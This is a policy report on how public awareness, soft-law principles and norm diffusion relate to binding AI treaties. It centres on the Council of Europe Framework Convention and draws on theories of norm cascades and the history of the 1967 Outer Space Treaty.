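# Public Awareness and Norm-Building Before Binding AI Treaties

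## What it means to build norms before a treaty

Norm-building before a treaty means settling how people ought to develop and use a technology before states accept legal duties about it. Governments, international organisations, companies and campaigners take part. In artificial intelligence (AI), this work gathered pace around 2019 and has since produced hundreds of principles, guides and frameworks. It has also contributed to one treaty devoted to AI, which is not yet in force. Some people regard the early documents as groundwork for binding rules, while others suspect governments of signing them to avoid such rules.

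### Awareness, shared understanding and soft norms

Building norms before a treaty involves three activities that can succeed or fail separately. Raising public awareness means informing people outside government about what a technology can do and what might go wrong. In May 2023, for example, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers around the world reported the statement, but it did not commit any government to anything.

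Building a shared understanding among governments means getting officials from different countries to work from the same account of the facts. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, took this as the starting point in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It recommended an independent scientific panel to survey AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties every year, and the UN has since created one.

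Agreeing on soft norms means writing down how states or companies should behave without making the text legally binding. An early example is the set of AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies.

People can be alarmed about AI while their government disputes the science with other governments, and ministers can sign principles that hardly any voters have heard of. A campaign can therefore change public opinion without affecting a negotiation, so each effect needs separate evidence.

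### Norm, soft law, treaty

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not any law requires it. For example, many people now expect chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and that expectation would be a norm even if no legislature had taken it up.

A treaty is an agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it. A state that signs shows that it means to consider joining, but it takes on the treaty's duties only after it has ratified, usually with approval at home, and the treaty has entered into force.

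Soft law lies between the two. Scholars have used the term for years without agreeing on its meaning, as Guzman and Meyer observed in *International Soft Law* (2010). In *Soft Law* (2009), Thuerer defined it as commitments that are more than policy statements but less than law in the strict sense, such as codes of conduct and the resolutions of international organisations. He also counted treaties that are not yet in force. Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding “Soft Law”*, included legal instruments as well as non-legal ones, provided that they leave a great deal of discretion to the party under the obligation. This report's working definition draws on both. Soft law means written international commitments that are not legally binding, or that bind only weakly because they are vague or have no one to apply them. Hardening is the process by which a soft commitment becomes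 binding national or international law.

### Three ways in which a commitment can be hard

Whether a text is binding is only part of what makes it strong. *The Concept of Legalization*, a 2000 paper by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, proposes measuring international commitments on three separate scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is the degree to which the rule spells out, without ambiguity, what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, authority to interpret and apply the rule.

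The OECD's accountability principle, for example, is roughly that the people and organisations who build or run AI systems should answer for whether the systems work properly, according to their role and the circumstances. Obligation is low because the text is a recommendation. Precision is also low, since two governments could do quite different things and both say they had followed it. As for delegation, OECD staff collect information about national policies but have no authority to rule that a government has fallen short.

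The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, scores very differently. It was legally binding and precise, requiring each side to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. But delegation was low, since American and Soviet officers inspected each other's sites and complaints went to a joint commission of the two governments. When the United States later accused Russia of fielding a banned missile, no third party had the authority to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

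The three scales matter for AI because a commitment can move along one without moving along the others. For example, a voluntary pledge can become more exact while remaining voluntary, and a principle can be written into a treaty but still be vague.

### What binds states on AI today

Existing law limits what states may do with AI, even though few laws mention it. Human rights treaties and the laws of war apply to a government's conduct whether it acts through a clerk, a soldier or a computer program. But these rules are general, and how they apply to AI is often unclear.

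The strongest binding cross-border rules written for AI are regional. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (EU Monitor, 2025) describes it as the first comprehensive regulation on AI. The Act's legal force comes from the EU's founding treaties, so it is better evidence of what states can do when they already share a legislature and a court than of what they can do when they share neither.

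No treaty devoted to AI is in force as of December 2026. The nearest thing to one is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights.

### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

Work on the treaty began in 2019, when the Council of Europe's ministers asked a committee whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Eleven non-member states later joined the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico. The Council of Europe opened the final text for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

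A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and procedures first and leaves specific limits to later agreements. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the choice of this form to a December 2020 feasibility study, which gave three reasons: detailed legal duties for AI might be premature, states would more readily bind themselves to broad ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Governments prefer soft law for much the same reasons, so the treaty had some of soft law's features from the start.

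The treaty's rules cover the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, wherever the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must take measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and manage risks. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Stoyanova compared successive drafts and concluded that the negotiators lowered the level of protection over time, notably by deciding to regulate private actors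 only indirectly. But she thinks the treaty's abstract wording need not mean weaker obligations, and that courts could use its principles to develop human rights law.

The treaty's exemptions are wide. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and the country's own democratic institutions. During the drafting, ECNL (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called a blanket exemption unjustifiable. It noted that existing human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security, but only where the law clearly provides for the restriction and it is necessary and proportionate. The explanatory report partly addresses this objection by repeating the tests of necessity and proportionality and by keeping ordinary police work within the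 treaty as long as national security is not at stake. But the treaty creates no international body that can overrule a government on whether national security is at stake. The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee nonetheless welcomed the finished draft in a report by Ævarsdóttir (2024), *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, because it considered legal regulation of AI necessary.

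The treaty will enter into force a little over three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May, and in late October it was still the only party listed as having done so in the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Even if the remaining ratifications had all arrived the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

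The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, so the three must come from the Council's 19 other members. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none has ratified after more than two years. On Thuerer's definition, the first treaty on AI is therefore soft law for now.

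Once in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI will rank high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. Many of its duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose existing laws suffice may have nothing to change. Article 15 includes the expectation that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, but parties need only "seek to ensure" this, "as appropriate for the context". Parties will report to a conference of their own representatives, settle disputes by negotiation, and appoint their own national overseers.

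The drafting history offers a small, well-documented case of hardening, in which non-binding texts supplied material for a binding one. The negotiators took the treaty's definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding text, as revised in November 2023, partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms. They also listed the OECD principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and a G7 code of conduct among the documents they had taken into account. The list does not establish whether there would have been a treaty without these texts.

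### Why it is not a treaty on advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their more capable successors. A government worried that such a system might escape its developers' control, or help someone make a biological weapon, would get little help from the Framework Convention. According to the explanatory report, the treaty does not aim to regulate AI technologies as such. It contains no capability threshold above which special rules apply and no common safety test. Each party must assess for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

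The research exemption matters most here. The treaty does not apply to systems that developers have not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and run it internally for months before most of the treaty's duties applied. The treaty also exempts military systems at every stage.

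Read generously, the treaty offers some basis for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A catastrophe would violate human rights on a vast scale, Article 16 provides for testing before first use "where appropriate", and Article 25 has parties exchange information about risks that arise in research. The preamble also mentions possible further instruments on specific issues, so governments could in principle add an agreement on advanced AI later. They would have to do so without China, at least at first, because China took no part in the drafting, and a state in that position can join only by invitation, after the treaty has entered into force and with the consent of every party.

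### Who has taken part so far

Soft agreements have also left out much of the world. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Framework Convention, and declarations from four ministerial meetings and summits between 2022 and 2024. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, and only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its group of Western European and allied states.

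The advisory body's figure excludes purely regional efforts, as well as UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, which reach far more countries. Several of the seven initiatives were also open only to members or invited guests, so a country may have been absent more because it was not eligible or invited than because it objected to the norms. A year later, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, still put the number of countries with no meaningful voice in AI governance at over 100. This makes it harder for soft norms to grow into a worldwide treaty, since most of the states whose consent it would need did not help write the norms.

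### The question for the evidence

Lawyers have long treated soft and hard law either as alternatives that states choose between or as complements, where one prepares the way for the other or fills it out. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) added that the two often work against each other. The Framework Convention fits more than one of these descriptions. Its drafters built on soft principles, but a government may meet its duty regarding private companies through voluntary measures, so soft commitments can replace hard ones even within a treaty.

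The question is whether public awareness, shared assessments and soft norms bring about binding rules on AI sooner, replace them, or delay them. Nobody can rerun the years since 2019 without the OECD principles, so the answer has to come from several imperfect kinds of evidence. Theories of how norms spread predict when a soft rule should become binding, and case histories from other fields, including failures, help check those predictions. Surveys and experiments measure what people think about AI risk and whether information changes it. The evidence from AI itself includes the scientific assessments, the record of companies and governments in keeping voluntary commitments, the long talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, and the negotiations on advanced AI up to December 2026.

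## Theories of how norms spread and soft rules become law

Political scientists have mostly asked how a new norm spreads from a few campaigners to most of the world's governments. International lawyers have asked why governments put some commitments into treaties and others into pledges, and when a pledge becomes a treaty. These questions need separate answers, because a norm can spread worldwide without a treaty, and governments can ratify a treaty they then ignore.

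### The norm life cycle

The best-known account of how norms spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). The paper reviewed research on subjects such as votes for women and the laws of war, and described a norm's life cycle in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Each stage involves different actors, motives and mechanisms.

A new norm emerges through norm entrepreneurs, the people, organisations or states that try to persuade others to accept it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to treating captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that sparing these people was compatible with their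 war aims. Finnemore and Sikkink find the motives of such campaigners hard to explain without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in a cause.

Persuasion often depends on how campaigners describe a problem. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support while they used that name, because many people approved of male circumcision. They won more once they called the practice genital mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

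Campaigners also need an organisation to work through, and its staff can help or hinder them. For instance, economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

Governments usually write a norm into international rules, or make some organisation responsible for it, before it spreads widely. This settles what the norm requires and what counts as breaking it, so governments can coordinate criticism of offenders. Soft law could do this for AI. But Finnemore and Sikkink do not consider the step essential, since women's suffrage began to spread quickly before international rules called for it.

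The tipping point is the level of acceptance after which further states adopt a norm mainly because others have. The rapid spread that follows, called the norm cascade, relies more on imitation than persuasion, and governments may join without any pressure from their own citizens. States that have already joined encourage others by praising newcomers and criticising the rest, sometimes with sanctions or rewards. International organisations and campaign groups add to the pressure by monitoring who complies.

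Governments give in to this pressure partly because their citizens compare them with other governments, so a bad reputation abroad can weaken them at home. They may also want to show that they belong to a group, such as liberal or European states, and their leaders want others to think well of them. The evidence for the last two motives comes largely from psychological research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalising from people to states is difficult.

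At the end of the cycle, people follow the norm out of habit. Few governments now debate whether women should vote or whether medics deserve protection in war. Professional training helps form this habit by teaching people what to value as well as how to do their jobs. In AI, a norm of testing models before release would reach this stage if engineers no longer considered skipping the tests.

### What the suffrage figures show

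The best numbers behind the life cycle come from a statistical study of women's suffrage by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which Finnemore and Sikkink use as their main example. After a convention at Seneca Falls in the United States demanded the vote for women in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to grant it. About forty-eight more did so over the next twenty years. The pace rose roughly tenfold, from one country every four years to more than two a year.

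The reasons for adoption changed as well. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. After 1930, some countries did so without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so great powers did not impose the norm on everyone else.

The figures fit a cascade, but imitation may not explain all of the acceleration. The twenty early adopters made up about a third of the world's states in 1930, which implies about sixty states in all. Adding the forty-eight later adopters gives sixty-eight, so some of the later ones were probably not independent states in 1930. A new country writing its first constitution had no old electoral law to defend. The period also included a world war, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that wars and depressions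 lead governments to look for new norms.

### How one state can stop a cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink say the tipping point is an empirical pattern that has no theoretical explanation yet. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out a simple model that offers one. His example was a crowd of people deciding whether to riot, but the model works just as well for governments deciding whether to accept a norm.

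Suppose each of ten states has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must join before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one state at each number. The state with a threshold of 0 joins without waiting for others. The state with a threshold of 1 then joins because there is one member, the state with a threshold of 2 joins because there are two, and the process continues until all ten have joined.

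If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the state with a threshold of 0 would join, because every other state would be waiting for at least two members. Yet nine of the ten governments would hold the same views as before, and the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

| Change to the original thresholds | Thresholds of the ten states | States that join |
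|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One state moves from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One state moves from 5 to 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| One state moves from 9 to 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

A cascade continues only if some state is ready to join at the current level of membership. An observer who sees five members cannot tell from that number whether the cascade is halfway through or finished, and knowing the average attitude of governments would hardly help. In the stalled case with one member, winning over any one further state would set off the full cascade, so a campaigner would do best to work on a state with a threshold of 2, which needs only one more member to join without persuasion.

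The model also shows why a popular pledge is weak evidence that a treaty would spread. A treaty is a bigger commitment, so suppose each state waits for one more state to join a treaty than it would for a pledge. The pledge thresholds run from 0 to 9, and all ten states sign. The treaty thresholds run from 1 to 10, so no state will go first and none joins. A successful pledge might lower the treaty thresholds by building trust, but the model can't show whether it would, because it treats thresholds as fixed. Real governments change their minds, hide their intentions and sometimes withdraw.

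### One third of the world, and the states that matter most

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, studies of past norms suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. About a third of states supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, just before support spread rapidly. The United Nations now has 193 members, so reaching a third would take 65 states.

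Whether AI norms have reached this level depends on what counts as adopting one. By the UN advisory body's count, 75 countries had joined at least one of seven AI initiatives, which is more than the threshold of 65. But they had joined different combinations of texts on different subjects, so they had not all accepted the same norm. If letting a General Assembly resolution pass without a vote counted as adoption, all 193 members would adopt a norm in a day. The threshold is also only a minimum. Researchers derived it from norms that did spread, so a norm with 65 supporters may still spread no further.

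Counting the states that have adopted a norm is most misleading when a few states hold most of the capability. A norm might, for example, forbid training AI systems above some level of capability without an outside safety test. If only companies in three countries could train such systems, the other 190 states could all adopt the norm, bringing in 98% of states, without affecting a single training run. Adoption by just those three countries would cover every run, even though they make up fewer than 2% of states.

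Critical states are those without whose participation a norm cannot achieve its purpose. Finnemore and Sikkink note that they differ from issue to issue. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because both produced them, while a country that had never made or used them was not. A state can also have unusual influence because of its moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. For norms about training the most capable AI systems, the United States and China are the obvious critical states, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

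Finnemore and Sikkink add that a cascade does not need every critical state, noting that the landmine ban spread although the United States refused to join. That precedent fits some AI norms better than others. A landmine ban protects people wherever a government observes it, and a country that requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines likewise protects its own users, whatever other countries do. But one dangerous AI system could harm people even in countries that had followed every rule, so a norm meant to prevent such a system could fail if a single country stayed out.

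### Norms that never spread

Many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Nobody knows what proportion fail, partly because researchers are more likely to study successful campaigns than failed ones. Finnemore and Sikkink mention one large failure, the temperance campaign against alcohol. It was as powerful as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, and many of the same people organised it, but it never won over a critical mass of states.

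Scholars have suggested that clear and specific norms may spread more easily than vague ones, as may norms that resemble something people already accept. Margaret Keck and Sikkink have argued that campaigns do well when they concern equal legal opportunity, or bodily harm to vulnerable people with a short causal chain between the act and the injury. If that is right, a norm against weapons that choose and kill people without human control has an advantage. A norm against losing control of a future AI system is harder to spread, because the harm has not happened and the causal chain leading to it is long and disputed.

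These explanations are easier to apply once the result is known. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, objected that these weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal, so their horror cannot explain why governments singled them out. The idea of a tipping point has the same weakness. Historians can place one in 1930 because they know what happened by 1950, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody could have predicted when or where it would occur.

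They suggest that a treaty's entry into force can serve as a rough sign that a norm has gained a critical mass. But negotiators choose how many ratifications a treaty needs, and for the Council of Europe's convention on AI they chose five. The measure is also circular for testing whether norms lead to treaties, since it uses the treaty as evidence of the norm.

### Why governments choose soft law

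The life cycle explains how a norm gains support, but not why governments then write it into a pledge rather than a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack list the usual advantages of a treaty: breaking it does more damage to a state's reputation, domestic courts may apply it, and it can set up bodies to monitor compliance and settle disputes, all of which make a state's promise easier to believe.

The same features make treaties slow to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that governments bargain harder over rules that will last longer, because they have more to lose from a bad clause. Governments can agree on a pledge faster and revise it more easily. A pledge may also spare them a fight over ratification, such as in the US Senate. Companies, campaign groups and the staff of international organisations can also write soft law themselves, but they need governments to make a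 treaty.

Guzman and Meyer also point out that when one state punishes another for breaking a treaty, for instance by restricting trade, both usually lose. Suppose that each violation of a rule does 5 units of harm, and that states expect four violations in a decade under a pledge, for a total of 20. Under a treaty, each violation also leads to a punishment that does another 4 units of harm to the two sides combined. If the treaty prevents only one violation, the remaining three do 9 units of harm each, or 27 in total, and the states are better off with the pledge. If it prevents three, the total falls to 9 and they are better off with the treaty. The choice therefore depends on how many violations the threat of punishment would prevent.

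Guzman and Meyer also expect governments to choose soft law when they doubt that a rule will suit future conditions. With a pledge, influential states can move away from an outdated rule and bring others with them, without a formal renegotiation. AI fits this description well, since a safety test that makes sense for one generation of models may be useless for the next. On this reasoning, governments will harden soft law when the technology settles down or violations become more harmful, and if neither happens they may have good reason to leave it soft.

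### Routes from soft law to a treaty

Shaffer and Pollack summarise three pathways to deeper cooperation that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described in 2004. Governments can ratify a broad treaty and make it more precise later. A small group of governments can agree on a treaty and admit more members over time. Governments can also start with a non-binding text and later make it binding. They can combine these pathways, for example by drafting a pledge, turning it into a treaty among a few states and then inviting others to join.

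The OECD's rules against bribing foreign officials began as soft law, with the United States as the main advocate. They became a binding convention in 1997, after European governments came to see the benefits of one. Rules that later become law can also start outside government. Bankers working through the International Chamber of Commerce wrote voluntary rules for letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay exporters. Those rules later became part of a UN convention and the commercial code used in the United States.

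A soft text can prepare for a treaty by settling vocabulary, as the OECD's definition of an AI system did for the Council of Europe's negotiators. When governments report on their policies and review one another's under such a text, they learn which measures work and may come to trust each other enough to accept binding duties. A rule can also become binding without a treaty if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. It then becomes customary international law, which binds all states except those that have persistently objected.

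Experts can speed up any of these routes. The political scientist Peter Haas studied what he called epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. Finnemore and Sikkink recount his study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies for the work and staff them with like-minded ecologists, who then ran the policy.

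This suggests how a scientific assessment of AI could lead to binding rules even if most voters never read it. But the experts have to agree, and governments have to give them some influence. Agreement on the science also doesn't settle who should bear the burden of acting on it. Shaffer and Pollack think this question comes up in almost every international negotiation, including technical ones about standards.

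### The framework convention

A framework convention, the form that the Council of Europe chose for its AI treaty, is the most deliberate way to move from general duties to specific ones. Its members meet regularly and can negotiate protocols, which are further treaties containing the actual limits. The treaties that protect the ozone layer are the best-known success. Because each protocol binds only the governments that separately consent to it, a government can join the convention before it knows what limits it could accept, but its signature is weak evidence that it will ever accept any.

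*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, compares a framework convention for AI with a series of separate treaties on separate problems. They criticise many proposals for new AI institutions for relying on loose analogies with existing bodies and skipping the details of treaty design. They conclude that a framework convention may be the most workable option, but that many earlier ones proved ineffective. They therefore favour a hybrid, in which a treaty with a wide scope also contains specific duties, and the means to carry them out, on issues where states already agree.

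The hybrid would protect against the main danger of a pure framework, that governments take the easy first step and never take the next. Its drawback is that governments would have to agree on something specific at the start, and a pure framework is attractive because it lets them put that off. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has few specific duties of the kind that Villalobos and Maas want, so it relies heavily on later agreements that nobody is obliged to make.

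### When soft law works against hard law

Shaffer and Pollack have a different view of what makes cooperation difficult, and on that basis they argue that soft and hard law often work against each other.

States can want a common rule but disagree about which one. Suppose that two powers both want a common standard for testing AI systems. Each values its own standard at 3, the other's at 2, and having no common standard at 0. Both gain from adopting either standard, and neither has a reason to break the agreement once it is made, but each has a reason to hold out for its own version. The more powerful side tends to get its way. Much writing on international law assumes instead that states want the same rule and that the problem is cheating. Monitoring and penalties can help with cheating, but they cannot resolve a disagreement over which rule to adopt.

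A quarrel of this kind gives governments a motive to undermine rules they dislike. Overlapping international organisations give them the opportunity, because a government that is losing in one can promote a competing text in another. Where there is little conflict over who gains, Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other, as the usual theories say. Where the conflict is sharp but only one organisation deals with the issue, the opportunities are limited, since most such bodies work by consensus and any state that likes the existing rule can block a rival. They expect soft and hard law to clash when the conflict is sharp and many organisations deal with the issue.

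Their main example is genetically modified food, which the European Union treated more cautiously than the United States did. The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes binding rulings on trade disputes, and it uses the voluntary standards of the Codex Alimentarius, an international food-standards body, as a benchmark. The EU therefore pressed for Codex standards that would support its caution, the United States resisted, and technical meetings turned into hard bargaining. The United States brought a WTO case in 2003. Three years later, the panel declined to say whether such foods are safe in general and faulted the EU itself only for undue delay.

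The voluntary body had become less flexible and the binding one less clear. Shaffer and Pollack think rival international agreements encouraged the panel's caution, although they admit nobody can know exactly what influenced its members.

In another of their cases, non-binding declarations helped to build one binding agreement and were also meant to weaken another. European governments adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, UNESCO adopted a worldwide one in 2001, and in 2005 148 countries backed a binding convention, with only the United States and Israel opposed. Studied alone, this would look like an ordinary success for soft law, but the EU wanted these texts largely as a counterweight to WTO rules that might open its film and television markets to American competition.

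Governments can also use hard law to hold back soft law. UN texts from 1982 and 1992 endorsed the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious environmental harm. The United States opposed attempts to rely on it in WTO disputes, and the panel in the food case declined to decide whether the principle had become customary law.

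These cases also give reason to doubt that soft law grows smoothly into hard law. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that scholars who describe it this way have drawn too many of their examples from subjects on which the United States and the EU agreed. If so, that agreement may have produced both the early pledges and the later treaties, and the pledges may have contributed less to the treaties than those scholars think.

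Shaffer and Pollack's argument does not apply directly to advanced AI, because they mostly describe governments using soft law to weaken treaties already in force, and there is no treaty on advanced AI. The corresponding worry is that a government opposed to binding limits could try to pre-empt a treaty by supporting a pledge, using it to calm public concern, occupy diplomats and claim that the matter is in hand. This is plausible, but the food and culture cases do not test it. It also assumes that a treaty was within reach, since a pledge cannot delay a treaty that governments would not have agreed to anyway.

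### How to tell which theory fits

The theories differ on when a soft norm should harden. In the life-cycle account, a clear norm has good prospects once about a third of states support it, including enough of the critical ones. Guzman and Meyer's reasoning suggests hardening a norm once its rules are stable enough to fix and penalties would prevent enough violations to be worth imposing. Haas focuses on whether experts agree and have influence inside governments. For Shaffer and Pollack, the leading powers must first agree on what they want and roughly who will bear the burden.

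A norm that keeps gaining supporters while the leading powers still disagree would help test the two theories. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, governments that stay out should face growing pressure, and some should give way even without a campaign at home. Shaffer and Pollack's theory implies that those governments should sponsor competing texts in organisations that suit them better, and that the texts should coexist for years.

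The excuses governments make are also evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed that the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do unless it recognised a norm against them. Silently ignoring an AI pledge is therefore a worse sign for the norm than breaking it and offering a justification.

Governments that support a pledge and also vote to open treaty negotiations probably see the pledge as a first step. If its main sponsors oppose negotiations and proposed it just as support for a treaty was growing, they are more likely to be trying to pre-empt the treaty. Even then, a government may sincerely want to try a rule out before making it binding. Its later conduct is better evidence of its intent, especially whether it accepts a more exact and binding version once the trial has gone well.

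## Case histories in which early norms led to treaties

Four treaties, on outer space, hazardous chemicals, the ozone layer and landmines, followed earlier steps that were not binding under international law. Because all four cases ended in a treaty, they cannot show how often a non-binding norm leads to one, but they are more useful for showing what the early steps contributed. Those steps gave the outer space treaty much of its wording, the chemicals treaty a working procedure, the ozone treaty a market that had already begun to change, and the landmines treaty a group of governments willing to go first.

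### Outer space

Lawyers were writing about space long before anyone reached it, and Vladimir Mandl, a Czechoslovak lawyer, published the first book on space law in 1932. Space law became a practical question in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many lawyers thought governments had lost control of the atomic bomb in the 1940s because the technology had developed faster than the law, and they wanted rules for space before that happened again. Others thought it was too early. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, cites a US Navy lawyer who compared making such rules to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. In 2020, the Council of Europe's feasibility study gave a similar reason for keeping an AI convention general.

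The United States made several early proposals. In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to agree that no country could claim the Moon or the planets, conduct warlike activities there, or put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He modeled this on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had banned new territorial claims and military activity on the continent. In December 1961 the Assembly adopted an American text stating that international law applies in space and that all states may explore space but may not claim it.

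The Soviet Union would not agree to keep space peaceful unless the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it stationed shorter-range missiles, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected to any ban without inspections, because Soviet engineers could then secretly develop an orbital weapon while American engineers stopped work.

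In July 1962 a United States nuclear test called Starfish Prime brought the danger to public attention. The bomb exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out street lamps in Hawaii and damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first. More than seven hundred British scientists asked governments to discuss such experiments openly before carrying them out, and newspapers in many countries condemned the test. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October.

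Soviet policy changed during 1963. The Soviet Union had begun to get useful pictures from its own spy satellites, and it stopped objecting to American ones. In August it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with the United States and Britain, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It then dropped its demand about foreign bases. *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* (Cleveland and Meeker, 1963), a State Department memorandum from the time of the test-ban talks, had already suggested that the talks and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing had improved the prospects for agreement on space law.

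President Kennedy had asked whether a declaration alone, without inspections, might serve American interests. His officials came to support the idea, partly because they expected American tracking systems to detect launches and objects in orbit.

Two non-binding texts followed. On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. On 13 December it adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote. The Declaration repeated the principles of 1961 and added others, including that states are responsible for damage their spacecraft cause and should help astronauts in distress.

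The Declaration's lack of legal force soon became a concern. In February 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon, and American officials worried that astronauts might get there before a binding ban on territorial claims was in place. Another reason for wanting a treaty, according to an assessment in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), was that the Soviet government had proved much more reluctant to break treaties than UN resolutions. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80% of the content when talks began in July.

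Much of this agreement came from the earlier texts. Dembling (1997), a former member of the US delegation, traced the origins of each article in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*. The first three articles, which include the ban on national claims, largely codify the first four paragraphs of the Declaration. Article VII, on liability for damage, essentially repeats its eighth paragraph. Article IV makes the October 1963 resolution on weapons of mass destruction binding and also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, in language close to that of the Antarctic Treaty.

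The hardest disputes were about practical matters that the Declaration had not settled. The Soviet Union wanted a rule that any country hosting one space power's tracking station must offer the others the same terms. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, warned that if Moscow insisted, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. Soviet negotiators eventually gave way in exchange for a rule that visits to another country's Moon base be reciprocal and require advance notice. Both drafts had included articles on settling disputes, but the two sides dropped them to save time. The treaty therefore raised obligation but not delegation on the scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed.

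The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, a little over three years after the Declaration, and sixty countries signed that day. It entered into force in October. Kolosov (1997), in *Background and History of the Outer Space Treaties*, thought the treaty would hardly have been possible without the Declaration. Countries quickly agreed on the articles that repeat the Declaration, which supports this view. But the easing of tension after the Cuban crisis helped both texts, and governments that were ready to endorse the principles in 1963 might have accepted a treaty without a declaration first.

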